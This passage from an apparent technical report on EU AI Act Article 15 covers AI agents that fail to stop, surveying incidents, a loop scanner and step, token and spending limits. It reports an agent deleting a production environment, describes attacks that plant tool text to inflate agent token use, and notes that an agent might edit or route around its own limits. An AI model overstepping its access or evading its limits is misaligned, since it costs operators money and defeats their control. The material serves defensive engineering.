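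The work could go faster, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional, temporary measures in October 2025 to speed up the AI standards. Nannini and colleagues report that these measures let six of the most delayed drafts go straight to publication after a successful enquiry vote, with completion planned for the last quarter of 2026. But the draft standard on risk management, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), only went out for enquiry in May 2026, and the robustness project started three months later, so it looks very unlikely to meet the original target.

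### What a provider can rely on in the meantime

The lack of a standard does not stop the software firm from selling its recruitment agent. For employment systems, the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The firm therefore judges first whether its protection is adequate, and an authority may later disagree.

The text of Articles 8, 9 and 15 is the most secure basis for that judgement. AESIA's guide helps turn that text into measures, although other countries' authorities do not have to follow it. The existing technical standards are less helpful. Tamponi and colleagues describe the one international robustness standard that Europe had adopted, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, as highly generic. The standard surveys ways to assess neural networks, but an agent also depends on tools, retry rules and the program that runs its loop.

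A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a popular international standard for managing AI, should not reassure a buyer about Article 15 either. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting it in Europe, but as ETUC explains, nobody intends it to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 15. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk, but do not settle how robust those systems must be. As of early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. If standards remain unavailable, the Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", which give providers a similar presumption of conformity. A provider should check for all of these before it finalises its design, because any of them could make a justification written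 in 2026 out of date.

### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough for agents

Even a finished standard may not mention agents. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned part on accuracy as not specific to any sector, and neither the Act nor the drafts use "agent" as a legal category. Experts disagree about whether leaving agents out is a defect.

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) accept that Article 15's robustness requirement is relevant, but argue that the Act approaches it too narrowly. They say it concentrates on technical redundancy and gives too little attention to failures typical of agents, such as objectives that shift gradually or breakdowns that appear only after long use. They want the standards to address agents explicitly, and one of their priorities is how accuracy, consistency and robustness should apply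 to open-ended tasks.

Some of the incidents cited to show the urgent need for better Article 15 standards would not have come under them. One is a 13-hour outage in December 2025, after Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment. The standards would not have applied to Kiro unless its intended purpose had included a high-risk use.

Nannini and colleagues defend the neutral approach, arguing that lawmakers chose it deliberately to avoid rewriting the definitions whenever AI architectures changed. The features that distinguish agents, such as planning, using tools and acting without approval for each step, increase risks that the Act already covers in principle. Nannini and colleagues add that the draft risk-management standard requires providers to consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is, and that the standards' drafters have recognised that agents raise distinct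 problems.

A weakness of this defence is that most of the drafts are confidential. Nannini and colleagues describe the drafts' scope and infer from the Act what they would have to contain, but do not show that any draft requires limiting runs or detecting loops. They also conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

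Tamponi and colleagues propose a compromise in which general standards would set the shared principles and terms, and more specific ones would identify the risks and suitable tests for each field. Providers could add new methods to a shared repository, so the guidance would go out of date more slowly. The Commission's request to the standards bodies already allows for specialised standards where appropriate.

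The neutral wording of Article 15 seems broad enough for runaway agents, since it covers a tool that keeps failing whatever the system's architecture. But providers lack an agreed way to show that their protection is sufficient. A standard would help if it set out how to derive a step limit from a system's normal runs and from the harm that a delay or an early stop would cause. A universal limit would not solve the problem, because 40 steps may be too many for an agent that handles emergency calls and too few for one that reads long case files.

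## Finding the ways an agent can fail to stop

A provider needs a list of hazards before it designs any controls, because it cannot choose a sensible limit until it knows what could keep its agent running and who would be harmed. For each hazard, it records the trigger, the sequence of calls that repeats, and the people affected. It can find some hazards in past incidents and in the agent's own code, but those that depend on outside systems or attackers are easy to overlook.

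### What went wrong in four real cases

A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. When the agent reached a corrupted null value (a field with no usable content), the formatting tool it called for that record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultancy Mandiant, is the original source for the incident, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details.

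No ceiling on calls or spending stopped the run. The average call cost about $3.30, so a cap of 200 calls would have ended it at roughly $670. The run made more than 15,000 calls an hour, or over four a second, which is fast for an agent that waits for each result before choosing its next call. It had probably branched into several runs working at once, in which case a separate limit on each branch might not have helped much.

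The agent could disrupt transactions because it had direct write access to the billing databases. If it had only been able to propose corrections, the same loop would have wasted money without affecting anyone's payments.

Churchill does not report how anyone noticed the run, and argues that adversarial testing could not have caught the problem because nobody attacked the agent. That is fair for tests that imitate attackers, but a test that gave the agent a broken record might well have exposed the problem.

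In another case, on 25 June 2026, developers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that a single message could use up their whole allowance. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026) that OpenAI traced the drain to several faults acting together: automatic code reviews ran too often, the agent created unnecessary subtasks, background jobs kept retrying, and the usage counter was partly wrong. OpenAI reversed the changes responsible and restored the allowances.

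Each user's allowance was a hard limit and did cap consumption, but background jobs drew on the same allowance as the user's own requests. When it ran out, the user lost the service because of work they had not asked for. The background jobs lacked a separate, smaller limit. The faulty counter is a separate hazard, because a spending limit only works if the program counts correctly.

An agent can also run away while it waits for something. The software firm Relux Works found this in its own records after Codex used up a weekly allowance in a day. Its *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* explains that Codex's goal mode restarts the model 0.03 seconds after each step. If the agent is waiting for a slow job, the mode requires it to keep checking the job to prove it is still waiting. Only one of the available models had a tool for pausing.

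Each check sends the whole history to the model again, which in these sessions meant hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 300,000 tokens a check, a hundred checks send 30 million input tokens, even if the job is running normally. A minimum pause between checks, or a cap on their number, would have prevented most of this token use.

Costs can also continue after a run has ended, because any server the agent started still incurs charges. A cap on the agent's steps would not end them. InfoQ (2026) traces the large cloud bill in the DN42 incident to a single credential that allowed unrestricted creation of cloud resources and had no spending limit.

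### Tracing the loops in an agent's code

To find loops before an agent is released, rather than after an incident, Hou and colleagues built IAL-SCAN, a scanner for "infinite agentic loops" (IALs). It reads the agent's code in four stages, without running it.

1. **It turns the code into a graph.** The scanner records every loop, model call, tool call and addition to the message history, along with any limits and exits. It also translates the features of eight agent frameworks into the same form, because a framework can repeat a call without any visible loop in the developer's code. The points of the graph are the parts of the program that matter for repetition, and arrows show which part can lead to which.
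2. **It finds the cycles.** A cycle is a group of points from which the program can return to where it started. The scanner leaves exits out at this stage, so that a possible way out does not hide the cycle. It keeps a cycle only if the agent can reach it in normal use and it involves agent actions, costly calls or a growing history.
3. **It identifies what controls continuation.** This may be fixed code, the model's output, a tool's result, an error, the state of an outside system, or a mixture.
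4. **It checks whether a limit covers the cycle.** A limit counts only if it constrains the path that repeats. The scanner treats a limit as inadequate if a developer has disabled it or if the program can bypass it.

The last stage catches a mistake that is easy to make when checking code by hand. Suppose the recruitment agent's scorer may take up to five steps to produce a score, and a separate check rejects any score in the wrong format and restarts the scorer. A developer who searches the code for a limit will find the five-step cap, but it only covers each attempt, and nothing limits the number of attempts. If a job application contains something that always breaks the format, the agent will keep producing and rejecting scores. The cap is a hard limit but not an effective limit, because it does not cover the whole path that can repeat.

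After these stages, a language model reviews the remaining candidates and removes those that look harmless. It cannot add new ones, and the scanner accepts a removal only if the code supports the model's reason.

### What the scanner found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 public Python projects that use agents, and it reported 74 possible failures. Two of the researchers reviewed each one independently, resolved their disagreements, and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The table shows the patterns they found, with an invented example of each for the recruitment agent.

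| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Equivalent in the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | It asks for a new score whenever the format is wrong |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | It queries the database for as long as the model requests it |
| Conversations between agents without a limit | 14 | The scoring agent and a reviewing agent keep answering each other |
| Workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 | A failed check sends the application back to document reading |
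| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 | The agent treats its own notification as a new application |
| Other feedback between agents | 5 | An evaluator keeps asking for a better assessment |

The first three patterns account for 47 of the 68 failures. One of the unlimited retries is in the LiteRAG project, which requests a plan from a model until it gets one it can read. The code discards each error, so if the model keeps producing unreadable plans, the program keeps calling it indefinitely and nobody sees an error message.

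Well-resourced developers make these mistakes too. A virtual assistant from NVIDIA's collection of AI blueprints responds to an empty answer from the model by adding "Respond with a real output" to the history and calling the model again. Nothing limits how often it can do this, and the history grows each time.

The LangGraph and AutoGen frameworks account for 45 of the failures. Both let developers create loops by connecting components, so searching the code for loop statements would miss these loops. The count does not show that the two frameworks are riskier than the others, because it is not adjusted for how many projects use each one.

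A confirmed failure means that nothing in the code guarantees that the agent will stop. The researchers established this by reading the code, so the results don't measure how often these agents fail to stop in use. An agent with an unlimited retry may work for years if the error that triggers the retry never occurs.

General-purpose language models did worse at the same job. Hou and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the 264 projects in which the scanner's first stages had found candidates. They used it both as a coding agent that could explore a whole project and as a reviewer that read files one by one.

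| Method | Alerts | Confirmed failures found, of 68 | Average tokens per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL-SCAN | 74 | 68 | 4,200 |
| Coding agent | 140 | 50 | 141,900 |
| File-by-file reviewer | 183 | 23 | 18,100 |

The comparison favours IAL-SCAN in two ways. The list of 68 failures contains only failures IAL-SCAN had found, so it could not miss any. The researchers also restricted the language models to save money. The coding agent had three minutes per project and hit a time or error limit in 75 projects, and the file-by-file reviewer read only 12,958 of 34,634 files, many of them in part. A newer model with more time might do much better. Still, the coding agent used over 30 times as many tokens and missed 18 known failures, so a clean review from a coding agent does not prove that a provider's agent will stop.

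### Why 91.9% precision says little about missed failures

The headline result is a precision of 91.9%, which is the share of reported failures that turned out to be real:

precision = real failures reported / all failures reported = 68 / 74 = 91.9%

A provider who wants to know whether its agent is safe needs a different figure, called recall:

recall = real failures reported / all real failures that exist

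Precision can be high while recall is low. A scanner that reported one obvious failure and missed a thousand others would have a precision of 100%.

IAL-SCAN's recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the failures in those projects. Hou and colleagues partially checked it by examining 239 places that only the language models had flagged. Seven were real failures that IAL-SCAN had missed, which brings the known total to 75. IAL-SCAN found 91% of those.

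But this check covered only the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a candidate, not the other 6,285. If just one in a hundred of those 6,285 contained a single unlimited loop, there would be about 63 more failures, and the scanner would have found only 68 of 138, or 49%. Its precision would still be 91.9%. For the same reason, the 47 affected projects (0.7% of the total) are a minimum and not an estimate of how common the problem is.

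The results also varied between runs. The first stages always produced the same 340 candidates, but the language model filtered them differently each time. Three runs found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. With a smaller model as the filter, the scanner found only 41.

For a provider with a single agent, the filter is probably not worth the risk. It is useful across thousands of projects because 272 of the 340 candidates were false alarms. But the 264 projects had an average of only 1.3 candidates each, and a developer can read all the candidates for one agent in an afternoon. The false alarms may also be useful. In the six that survived the filter, a limit existed but was hard to find. For example, one agent relied on a framework's default of three iterations, which a later version could change.

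### Loops that a code scan does not show

IAL-SCAN covers only Python projects built with eight frameworks, and it has trouble with custom schedulers and stopping rules that depend on outside systems. Hou and colleagues left out wandering, floods of network traffic, exhausted infrastructure, tampered frameworks, and prompts designed to make a model use as much computing power as possible.

The method also checks whether a limit exists and covers the cycle, but not whether the number is sensible. The recruitment agent would probably pass with a limit of 5,000 steps, although a run that long could cause a candidate to miss out on the job.

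Some forms of multiplication involve no cycle. An agent can start 350 sub-agents at once without returning to an earlier point in its code. The resulting usage depends on what each sub-agent receives. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user compared two Codex sessions with about 350 sub-agents each. The session in which every sub-agent inherited a long history had 2.6 times the usage of the one that started fresh. This is one user's comparison, but the mechanism is plausible because the model has to process the inherited history separately for every sub-agent.

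Other loops appear only when systems are connected. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers testing whether they could draw agents into wasting resources got two agents to reply to each other for at least nine days. If each agent's program handles one incoming message, sends one reply and stops, a scan of either program finds nothing wrong.

The same experiment produced loops that outlast the agent's run. The agents created two endless loops in the operating system's command shell when given a monitoring task, and set up a scheduled job with no end date when asked to relay messages. In both cases, the agent can finish its own work properly and still leave behind something that keeps running. A provider should therefore list every tool that lets the agent schedule work, start a process or send a message that another system may answer automatically.

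Such a loop can be hard to identify, even for people watching it. The researchers designed the experiment after an earlier scare, in which two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other and their owner shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages.

### How often agents loop

The available rates differ widely because they measure different things. The 30–45% mentioned earlier is the share of tasks in which an agent repeated an identical call at least once, while the 12.4% is the share of test runs in which it made the same call for at least three steps in a row. At the second rate, the recruitment agent would repeat itself in about 12,400 of its 100,000 runs a year. Most of these would probably end by themselves, so neither percentage estimates how many runs would need to be stopped.

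In the records that Relux Works examined, 52 of 3,808 sessions ran in goal mode, and those 52 used half of all input tokens. An average goal-mode session therefore used about 72 times as many input tokens as an average session without it. Some of that use was worthwhile, since people presumably choose goal mode for long tasks, and the records come from a single firm. But if token use is this concentrated, an average over all runs will hide the problem, and a provider should look individually at the 1% of runs that use the most tokens.

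If a task has a clear end, a provider can use its own trial runs to measure how often an agent fails to recognize that it has finished. Repetition rates and token counts don't measure this. The recruitment agent's work is complete once it has saved a score and sent a reply, so any later step is unnecessary. If 500 of 10,000 trial runs continued past that point, the rate would be 5%. For open-ended tasks, a person has to read a sample of runs and judge when the agent had done enough.

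Looping rates measured in other agents are mainly useful for deciding what to look for, because the model, the tools and the wording of the instructions all affect how often an agent loops. An update can change any of them.

### Runs that somebody lengthens on purpose

An attacker may want an agent to run for as long as possible, which can leave the provider with a large bill or slow the service for everyone else. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list for applications based on language models. The category covers any application that lets people trigger excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, so it includes ordinary chatbots that somebody can flood with requests as well as runaway agents.

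The problem is harder to see in agents, because an attacker can lengthen a run while the task still succeeds. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) studies an attack of this kind, in which the attacker changes the text that a tool's server sends to the agent but leaves the model and the tool's functions unchanged. The altered text leads the agent to collect its result in many segments, with a long model output for each, but the agent still gives a correct answer.

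The damage can be expressed as a ratio:

amplification = output tokens with the altered text / output tokens with the original text

If a task normally takes 200 output tokens and the altered text makes the agent go through 40 segments of 1,000 tokens each, the total is 40,000 tokens, an amplification of 200. *Beyond Max Tokens* reports a maximum amplification of 658, which is not typical. The attacker must control a tool that the agent uses. A cap on the length of each model output would not prevent the attack, because the tokens are spread over many calls. *Clawdrain* (2026) applies the same idea to agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program.

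Checks on the quality of the agent's answers, such as comparing the recruitment agent's scores with those of human recruiters, would not detect such an attack either. The software firm would have to compare the length and cost of runs that use a tool before and after any change to it.

An attack can also use too few tokens to be noticed. The nine-day conversation in *Agents of Chaos*, started by someone other than the agents' owner, used only about 60,000 tokens, or under 7,000 a day, which is less than many single runs use. A spending alert would probably not have gone off, even though the agents were still using the owner's resources after more than a week.

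Whether Article 15(5) covers these attacks depends on their effects. The paragraph protects a system's use, outputs and performance, and the Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. An attack that makes each score cost ten times as much, but leaves the scores correct and on time, arguably changes none of the three. Counting an agent's hundreds of pointless calls as a change in its use would stretch the word and fit poorly with the Act's focus on harm to people.

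Article 15(5) applies more clearly when the attack causes delays. If a manipulated attachment keeps the recruitment agent busy until the daily budget is gone, the other applicants do not get their scores, and the system fails at its purpose. The provider may not know in advance whether an attack will cause delays or only add cost, and the same tool text could do either. It therefore makes sense to treat any path that an outsider can lengthen as an Article 15(5) hazard, and to record both the possible delay and the possible cost.

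Applicants are outsiders too, as are the operators of any verification service the recruitment agent consults, and the agent has to read whatever applicants send. For each source of text, the firm should check whether the text could cause the model to take another step, and whether anything other than the model would end the run.

### A hazard table for the recruitment agent

The software firm can make its own table by going through the agent's tools one at a time and asking what happens if each one fails, responds slowly, returns nothing or returns misleading text. It then adds the paths that run through other systems, such as email.

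The table below rates severity by the effect on people, not by cost. "High" means someone may lose the chance of a job, or the fault affects many applicants or one group in particular. "Medium" means limited harm to one applicant, or a delay that a recruiter can correct in time. "Low" means waste or annoyance.

These ratings assume the worst plausible timing. A database failure on the first day of a month-long vacancy may do no harm if it is fixed by the evening, while the same failure an hour before the deadline could exclude people. The table has no column for likelihood, which the firm can only estimate after trial runs.

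The automatic-reply loop in the last row consists of whole runs that trigger one another. Each run is short and ends normally, so a limit on the steps in a run would never take effect.

| Trigger | Repeating path | Who suffers | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant database stops responding | Query, error, same query | Applicants without a score when the vacancy closes | High |
| The database has no entry for a foreign university | Search, no match, slightly different search | Applicants with foreign diplomas, as a group | High |
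| One stuck run uses up the shared daily budget | Any path in this table | The rest of that day's applicants, who may number over 200 | High |
| A model update changes how the agent signals that it has finished | Answer, instruction to continue, another answer | All applicants until somebody reverses the update | High |
| A manipulated attachment or tool asks for further checks | Read, extra check, read again | Applicants waiting for their turn | High |
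| A verification service fails after receiving an applicant's details | Send details, error, send details again | The applicant, through repeated disclosure of personal data | Medium |
| A score fails the format check | Score, rejection, new score | The applicant, until a recruiter takes over | Medium |
| The mail server sends a message but reports an error | Send, error, send again | An applicant who gets the same rejection several times | Low |
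| A background check takes several hours | Ask for status, not ready, ask again | Mainly the firm, through higher costs | Low |
| An applicant's mailbox answers automatically | Acknowledgement, automatic reply, new run, acknowledgement | At first only the firm, then other applicants if the budget runs out | Low, rising to high |

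## Setting limits on steps, time, tokens and money

A hard limit ends a run regardless of why it kept going, so it also protects against faults that nobody listed in the hazard table. But each limit caps only one quantity, and a run can do a lot of damage while that quantity stays low, so most agents need several limits.

| What the limit counts | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Repetition and wandering within a run | Many tool calls in one step; a tool that hangs |
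| Elapsed time | Slow tools, long waits, harmful delays | Fast loops |
| Tokens | Growing histories, long outputs | Repetition in small calls; costs outside the model |
| Money | The combined cost of models and paid tools | Cheap repetition that harms people |
| Calls to one tool | Repeated requests to a failing service | Loops that alternate between tools |
| Irreversible actions | Duplicate emails, payments or deletions | Everything the agent does before it acts |
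| Depth and number of sub-agents | Multiplication | A single agent that loops by itself |

The most common limit is on steps. According to its reference page, TanStack's *maxIterations* counts model turns, not tool calls, and one turn can contain many parallel calls. If the model requests ten tool calls per turn, a 40-turn run makes 400 calls.

A time limit directly concerns the harm that delay does to applicants, but it does little against fast loops. The accounting agent that made over 15,000 calls in an hour would have made about 2,500 within a ten-minute limit. The clock also has to run outside the agent's cycle. If the program checks the time only between steps, a tool that hangs for six hours delays the run by six hours. OpenAI's development kit addresses this by letting developers set a timeout on an individual tool.

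A cap on calls to one tool can be much lower than a step limit, because the developer knows what the tool is for. The recruitment agent might need 40 steps to read a long file, but it has no reason to send an applicant's details to the verification service more than twice.

For actions that can't be undone, the cap should usually be the exact number the task needs, which for the recruitment agent is one reply per application. The program has to count attempts rather than successes, because a mail server may send a message and still report an error. It also has to store the count with the application, not with the run. Otherwise, an applicant's automatic reply could start a new run that is allowed to send another email.

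A limit on depth alone does not limit the number of sub-agents, as the earlier example of 111 agents on three levels showed. The depth limit in *Infinite recursion protection*, from the no-code app platform Bubble, would allow one workflow to start 1,000 others directly, because they would all be at the same depth.

### How token use grows with the number of steps

The earlier estimate of token use left out the starting context: the instructions, the tool descriptions and the application itself. Suppose this context is *B* tokens long, each step adds *a* tokens, and the program resends the whole history every time. Step *i* then sends *B* + *a*(*i* − 1) tokens, and a run of *n* steps sends

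total input = *nB* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

With *B* = 4,000 and *a* = 1,000, the totals are:

| Steps | Starting context, resent | Growing history, resent | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48,000 | 66,000 | 114,000 |
| 40 | 160,000 | 780,000 | 940,000 |
| 400 | 1,600,000 | 79,800,000 | 81,400,000 |

The last row assumes a model that accepts 403,000 tokens in one call, which not all models do. The bill usually grows more slowly than the token count, because many model companies charge less for input they have recently processed.

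The growth occurs even when every message is short. In an example from Microsoft's *Termination*, a guide to its AutoGen framework, one agent writes a haiku about Paris and another criticises it. The input rises from 30 tokens in the first call to 279 in the fifth.

A token limit catches this growth, but it can also stop runs that are working normally. Suppose the software firm caps each run at 500,000 input tokens. A looping agent that adds 1,000 tokens a step completes 28 steps within the cap. An ordinary 12-step run would exceed it if the second step read an applicant's attached portfolio of 50,000 tokens, because the program would resend the portfolio in each of the ten remaining steps and bring the total to 604,000. The firm could avoid this by replacing the portfolio with a short extract once the agent has read it.

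Agents can often slightly exceed their token limits as well. Strands Agents, an open-source agent kit, checks its token caps only at the start of each step, so one long response can overshoot them (Strands Agents, *strands.types.agent*). With this kind of check, the looping agent would reach 490,000 tokens after 28 steps, start a 29th, and stop at 522,000. The overshoot is harmless as long as the firm allows for it when setting the cap.

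A money limit also covers fees for paid tools, which matters if one verification costs more than several model calls. It needs an up-to-date price list, and its effect changes with prices. If the price per token halves, a $5 cap allows twice as many tokens.

### Defaults in the main frameworks

The main frameworks all offer limits, but the defaults differ, and so do the things they count.

| Framework | Default limit | What it counts |
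|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 25 | Supersteps |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 | Turns, each with one model call |
| CrewAI | 25 or 20, depending on the source | Iterations per task |
| AutoGen teams | None | Messages, tokens, seconds or other conditions the developer chooses |
| Microsoft Agent Framework workflows | 100 | Supersteps |

The LangGraph figure comes from *recursion_limit*, a reference page by LangChain, the company behind the framework. A superstep is a round in which the program runs every component that is ready and waits for all of them to finish. A developer, nirgi, logged a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed under a limit of 50, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* According to a reply based on the source code, all the tool calls that the model requests together count as one superstep, so the run took only about 33 to 35 supersteps.

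The same reply shows how to calculate how many model calls fit within the limit. In a simple agent, a round of tools follows every model call except the last, and starting the run takes one more superstep, so *n* model calls take 2*n* supersteps. The default limit of 25 therefore allows 12 model calls, exactly the length of the recruitment agent's typical run. If a developer later adds a component that runs before every model call, such as a privacy filter, each call takes three supersteps and only eight calls fit. The typical run would then exceed the unchanged limit and be cut off.

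OpenAI's guide to running agents does not state the default turn limit for its kit. A third-party copy of the version 0.6.0 reference, hosted by Tessl, lists it as 10 turns. With that limit, the recruitment agent could not finish a typical application.

LangGraph and OpenAI's kit both raise an error at the limit, and the work done so far can be hard to recover. In the forum thread *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's kit could not retrieve even the last tool result. Both frameworks can also stop without raising an error. OpenAI's kit accepts a handler that returns a prepared final answer, but the surrounding software must be able to distinguish this from a real answer. Otherwise, it could file "I couldn't finish" as an applicant's assessment. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter that lets a LangGraph program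 check how many steps remain and return its results before reaching the limit.

LangGraph developers can also set separate limits on model calls and tool calls, and reaching one of these limits ends the run normally. The reply to nirgi suggests using these as the working limits and keeping the superstep limit five to ten times above the worst case, to catch bugs. This is sensible because a developer can relate model calls to the task, while the number of supersteps depends on how the software is built.

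CrewAI's default limit is 25 iterations according to both *Customizing Agents*, from a copy of CrewAI's documentation, and codehalwell's *Agent API reference*, a third-party guide. A reply in the forum thread *Agent stops in the middle and never goes to the end* gives 20. Agents' ability to delegate work to others is off by default in the copied documentation but on by default in CrewAI's help page. The sources probably describe different versions, so a developer has to check the defaults in the installed version.

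CrewAI can also limit requests per minute, but does not by default. Such a limit slows a loop without ending it. At ten requests a minute, an agent stuck in a loop for a 48-hour weekend still makes 28,800 requests.

In AutoGen, the developer decides when a run stops and can combine several stopping conditions with "and" or "or". Using "and" can disable a limit. Suppose one agent writes, another reviews, and the developer sets a maximum of ten messages and a stop when the reviewer approves. The run ends after ten messages at the latest if these conditions are joined with "or", but with "and" it can continue until the reviewer approves, which may never happen.

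Microsoft's *AutoGen* page lists the framework as being in maintenance mode and directs new users to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. Developers who switch should check their limits, because the defaults differ. AutoGen's standard agent makes one round of tool calls unless the developer raises the limit, while its counterpart in the new framework keeps calling tools until it has a final answer. Microsoft's migration guide mentions "built-in safety mechanisms to prevent infinite loops" but does not describe them.

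Workflows in the new framework, which connect several components or agents, have a default limit of 100 iterations, according to codehalwell's *Microsoft Agent Framework*, a third-party guide checked against version 1.2.2. These iterations are apparently supersteps too. A superstep runs every component that has a message waiting, according to Microsoft's *Workflow Builder & Execution*. If each superstep runs five agents and each agent makes 20 model calls, the limit allows 10,000 model calls.

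The limit in force may also differ from the one in the developer's code. *I had set recursion_limit=100, but got error “Recursion limit of 25 reached”* describes such a case, and a reply suspected that another setting had overwritten the value when the agent started. The error message exposed that mismatch. If the code contained 25 and the real limit were 1,000, nobody would notice until a run got stuck.

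A developer's limit may also not apply to loops inside a framework. According to PraisonAI, another agent framework, some of its internal loops had fixed limits of 5, 10, 20 or 50 regardless of the developer's setting, until an update made them follow it.

### Why the limit has to sit outside the model

Ordinary code has to enforce a hard limit on steps. If the model is only instructed to stop after 40 steps, it could miscount or fail to act on the count, and text in an attachment could cause it to continue. Telling the model how many steps remain can still help it finish in time.

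CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Budget Caps* (2026), an anonymous how-to guide, includes a short program that sits between the model and its tools and refuses calls once a budget runs out. The placement is right, but the program updates its step counter and checks the clock only when the model requests a tool. If the recruitment agent kept producing scores that failed a format check, without calling any tool, neither the step limit nor the time limit would stop it. A complete guard has to count model calls as well as tool calls.

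The agent must also be unable to change or bypass its limit. An agent that can run commands may be able to edit the file that holds its limit, or start a script that calls the model directly with the same access key. A safer design routes every model call through a separate service that holds both the key and the usage counter.

Cloud companies also offer spending limits, which protect the account if the agent's own limits fail. According to CodeReport Global, AWS has a monthly limit that pauses a whole project, and Google Cloud is previewing caps for individual services. Pausing a project would stop every application in it, so the limit on each run should take effect long before the monthly limit does.

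An alert does not limit anything, because the run continues until somebody responds. If someone had stopped the accounting agent half an hour after an alert, that half hour alone would have cost about $25,000.

A prepaid balance limits total spending only if it can run out. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, checked his usage dashboard at dinner and saw that his weekend coding session had cost $1,000. He had set his prepaid wallet to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out. Many of Maxio's employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but Jenkins had no limit. The refill setting capped the size of each charge but not the number of charges, so he could have spent $10,000 over ten refills without any malfunction in the wallet.

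### Nested limits multiply

The multiplication that turned three layers of retries into 64 requests also applies to sub-agents, with much larger totals. Suppose the main agent may take 40 steps, and each step may start a sub-agent. Each sub-agent may also take 40 steps, each with one tool call, and the program allows four attempts at each call. Together these limits permit

40 × 40 × 4 = 6,400 attempts

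If every sub-agent also starts with 4,000 tokens and adds 1,000 a step, the 41 agents can send 41 × 940,000 = 38.5 million input tokens for one job application.

The total number of attempts is so large because every sub-agent and every tool call starts with a fresh allowance. Halving all three limits would reduce the total to 800, but it would leave the main agent with 20 steps, too few for many legitimate runs.

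The same thing happens when developers raise limits for longer tasks. *Configure Runtime Limits*, from the agent platform Inkeep, gives defaults of 10 transfers between sub-agents and 12 generation steps per sub-agent turn. For agents that run for hours, it suggests 50 and 30. If every transfer leads to a full turn, the permitted total rises from 120 steps to 1,500, although neither setting rises more than fivefold.

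To keep the limits from multiplying, the firm gives each application one budget, say 300 tool attempts and 2 million tokens, shared by the main agent, its sub-agents and all retries. The total cannot exceed 300 attempts, no matter how many sub-agents or retries there are.

A shared limit only works if the program updates the counter correctly when agents run in parallel. If ten sub-agents check the counter while one attempt is left, and the program subtracts attempts only afterwards, all ten go ahead. The program should therefore check and subtract in a single operation before each call. The number of tokens a call will use isn't known beforehand, but the program can reserve the most the call could use and return the unused tokens afterwards.

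Developers may have to build their own shared budget, because framework limits often reset with each request or run. Strands Agents counts each request to the agent separately, and AutoGen resets its termination conditions after every run. If a job queue automatically restarts failed runs, each restart would get a new allowance. The application should therefore keep one budget across all runs.

Individual limits are still useful within a shared budget, because without them one stuck sub-agent could use up everything the others need. They are useful within a daily budget for the same reason. A normal day's 274 applications use about 31 million input tokens, at 114,000 each. With a daily budget of 60 million tokens and no limit per application, a single run could use the whole budget before reaching 400 steps. A limit of 2 million per application would hold that run to about 3% of the budget.

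A fault that affects every run can still use up the daily budget. During a database outage, 30 stuck applications would be enough to do this. The program should therefore stop launching new runs when several in a row reach their limits.

### Choosing the number from legitimate runs

A sensible limit depends on how long legitimate runs take. The software firm should first collect trial runs in a test environment under a much higher limit than it expects to use, because if it capped trials at 40 steps, it could not tell how many runs needed 60. Someone then has to read the longest runs and remove those that were stuck. Otherwise, loops would count as normal behaviour and push the limit up.

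Long runs are rare, so estimating their share accurately takes many trials. If 100 of 10,000 trial runs legitimately need more than 40 steps, the true share is probably between about 0.8% and 1.2%, or 800 to 1,200 of the 100,000 applications a year. If 5 of 500 trial runs do, the observed share is also 1%, but the plausible range is about 300 to 2,300 applications.

The firm can then compare the cost of stopping legitimate runs with the cost of letting stuck ones continue. The table assumes that 500 runs a year get stuck, input tokens cost $3 per million, and a recruiter needs ten minutes to finish an application the limit cut off. The figures for limits of 60 and 80 are also invented.

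| Step limit | Legitimate runs cut off a year | Recruiter time for these | Input tokens per stuck run | Input cost of 500 stuck runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 167 hours | 0.94 million | $1,410 |
| 60 | 300 | 50 hours | 2.01 million | $3,015 |
| 80 | 100 | 17 hours | 3.48 million | $5,220 |

Raising the limit from 40 to 60 saves about 117 hours for $1,605, or $14 per hour saved. Going from 60 to 80 saves another 33 hours for $2,205, or $66 per hour saved. If a recruiter's time costs $40 an hour, 60 is the best of the three on cost alone, and the limit of 40 used so far is too strict.

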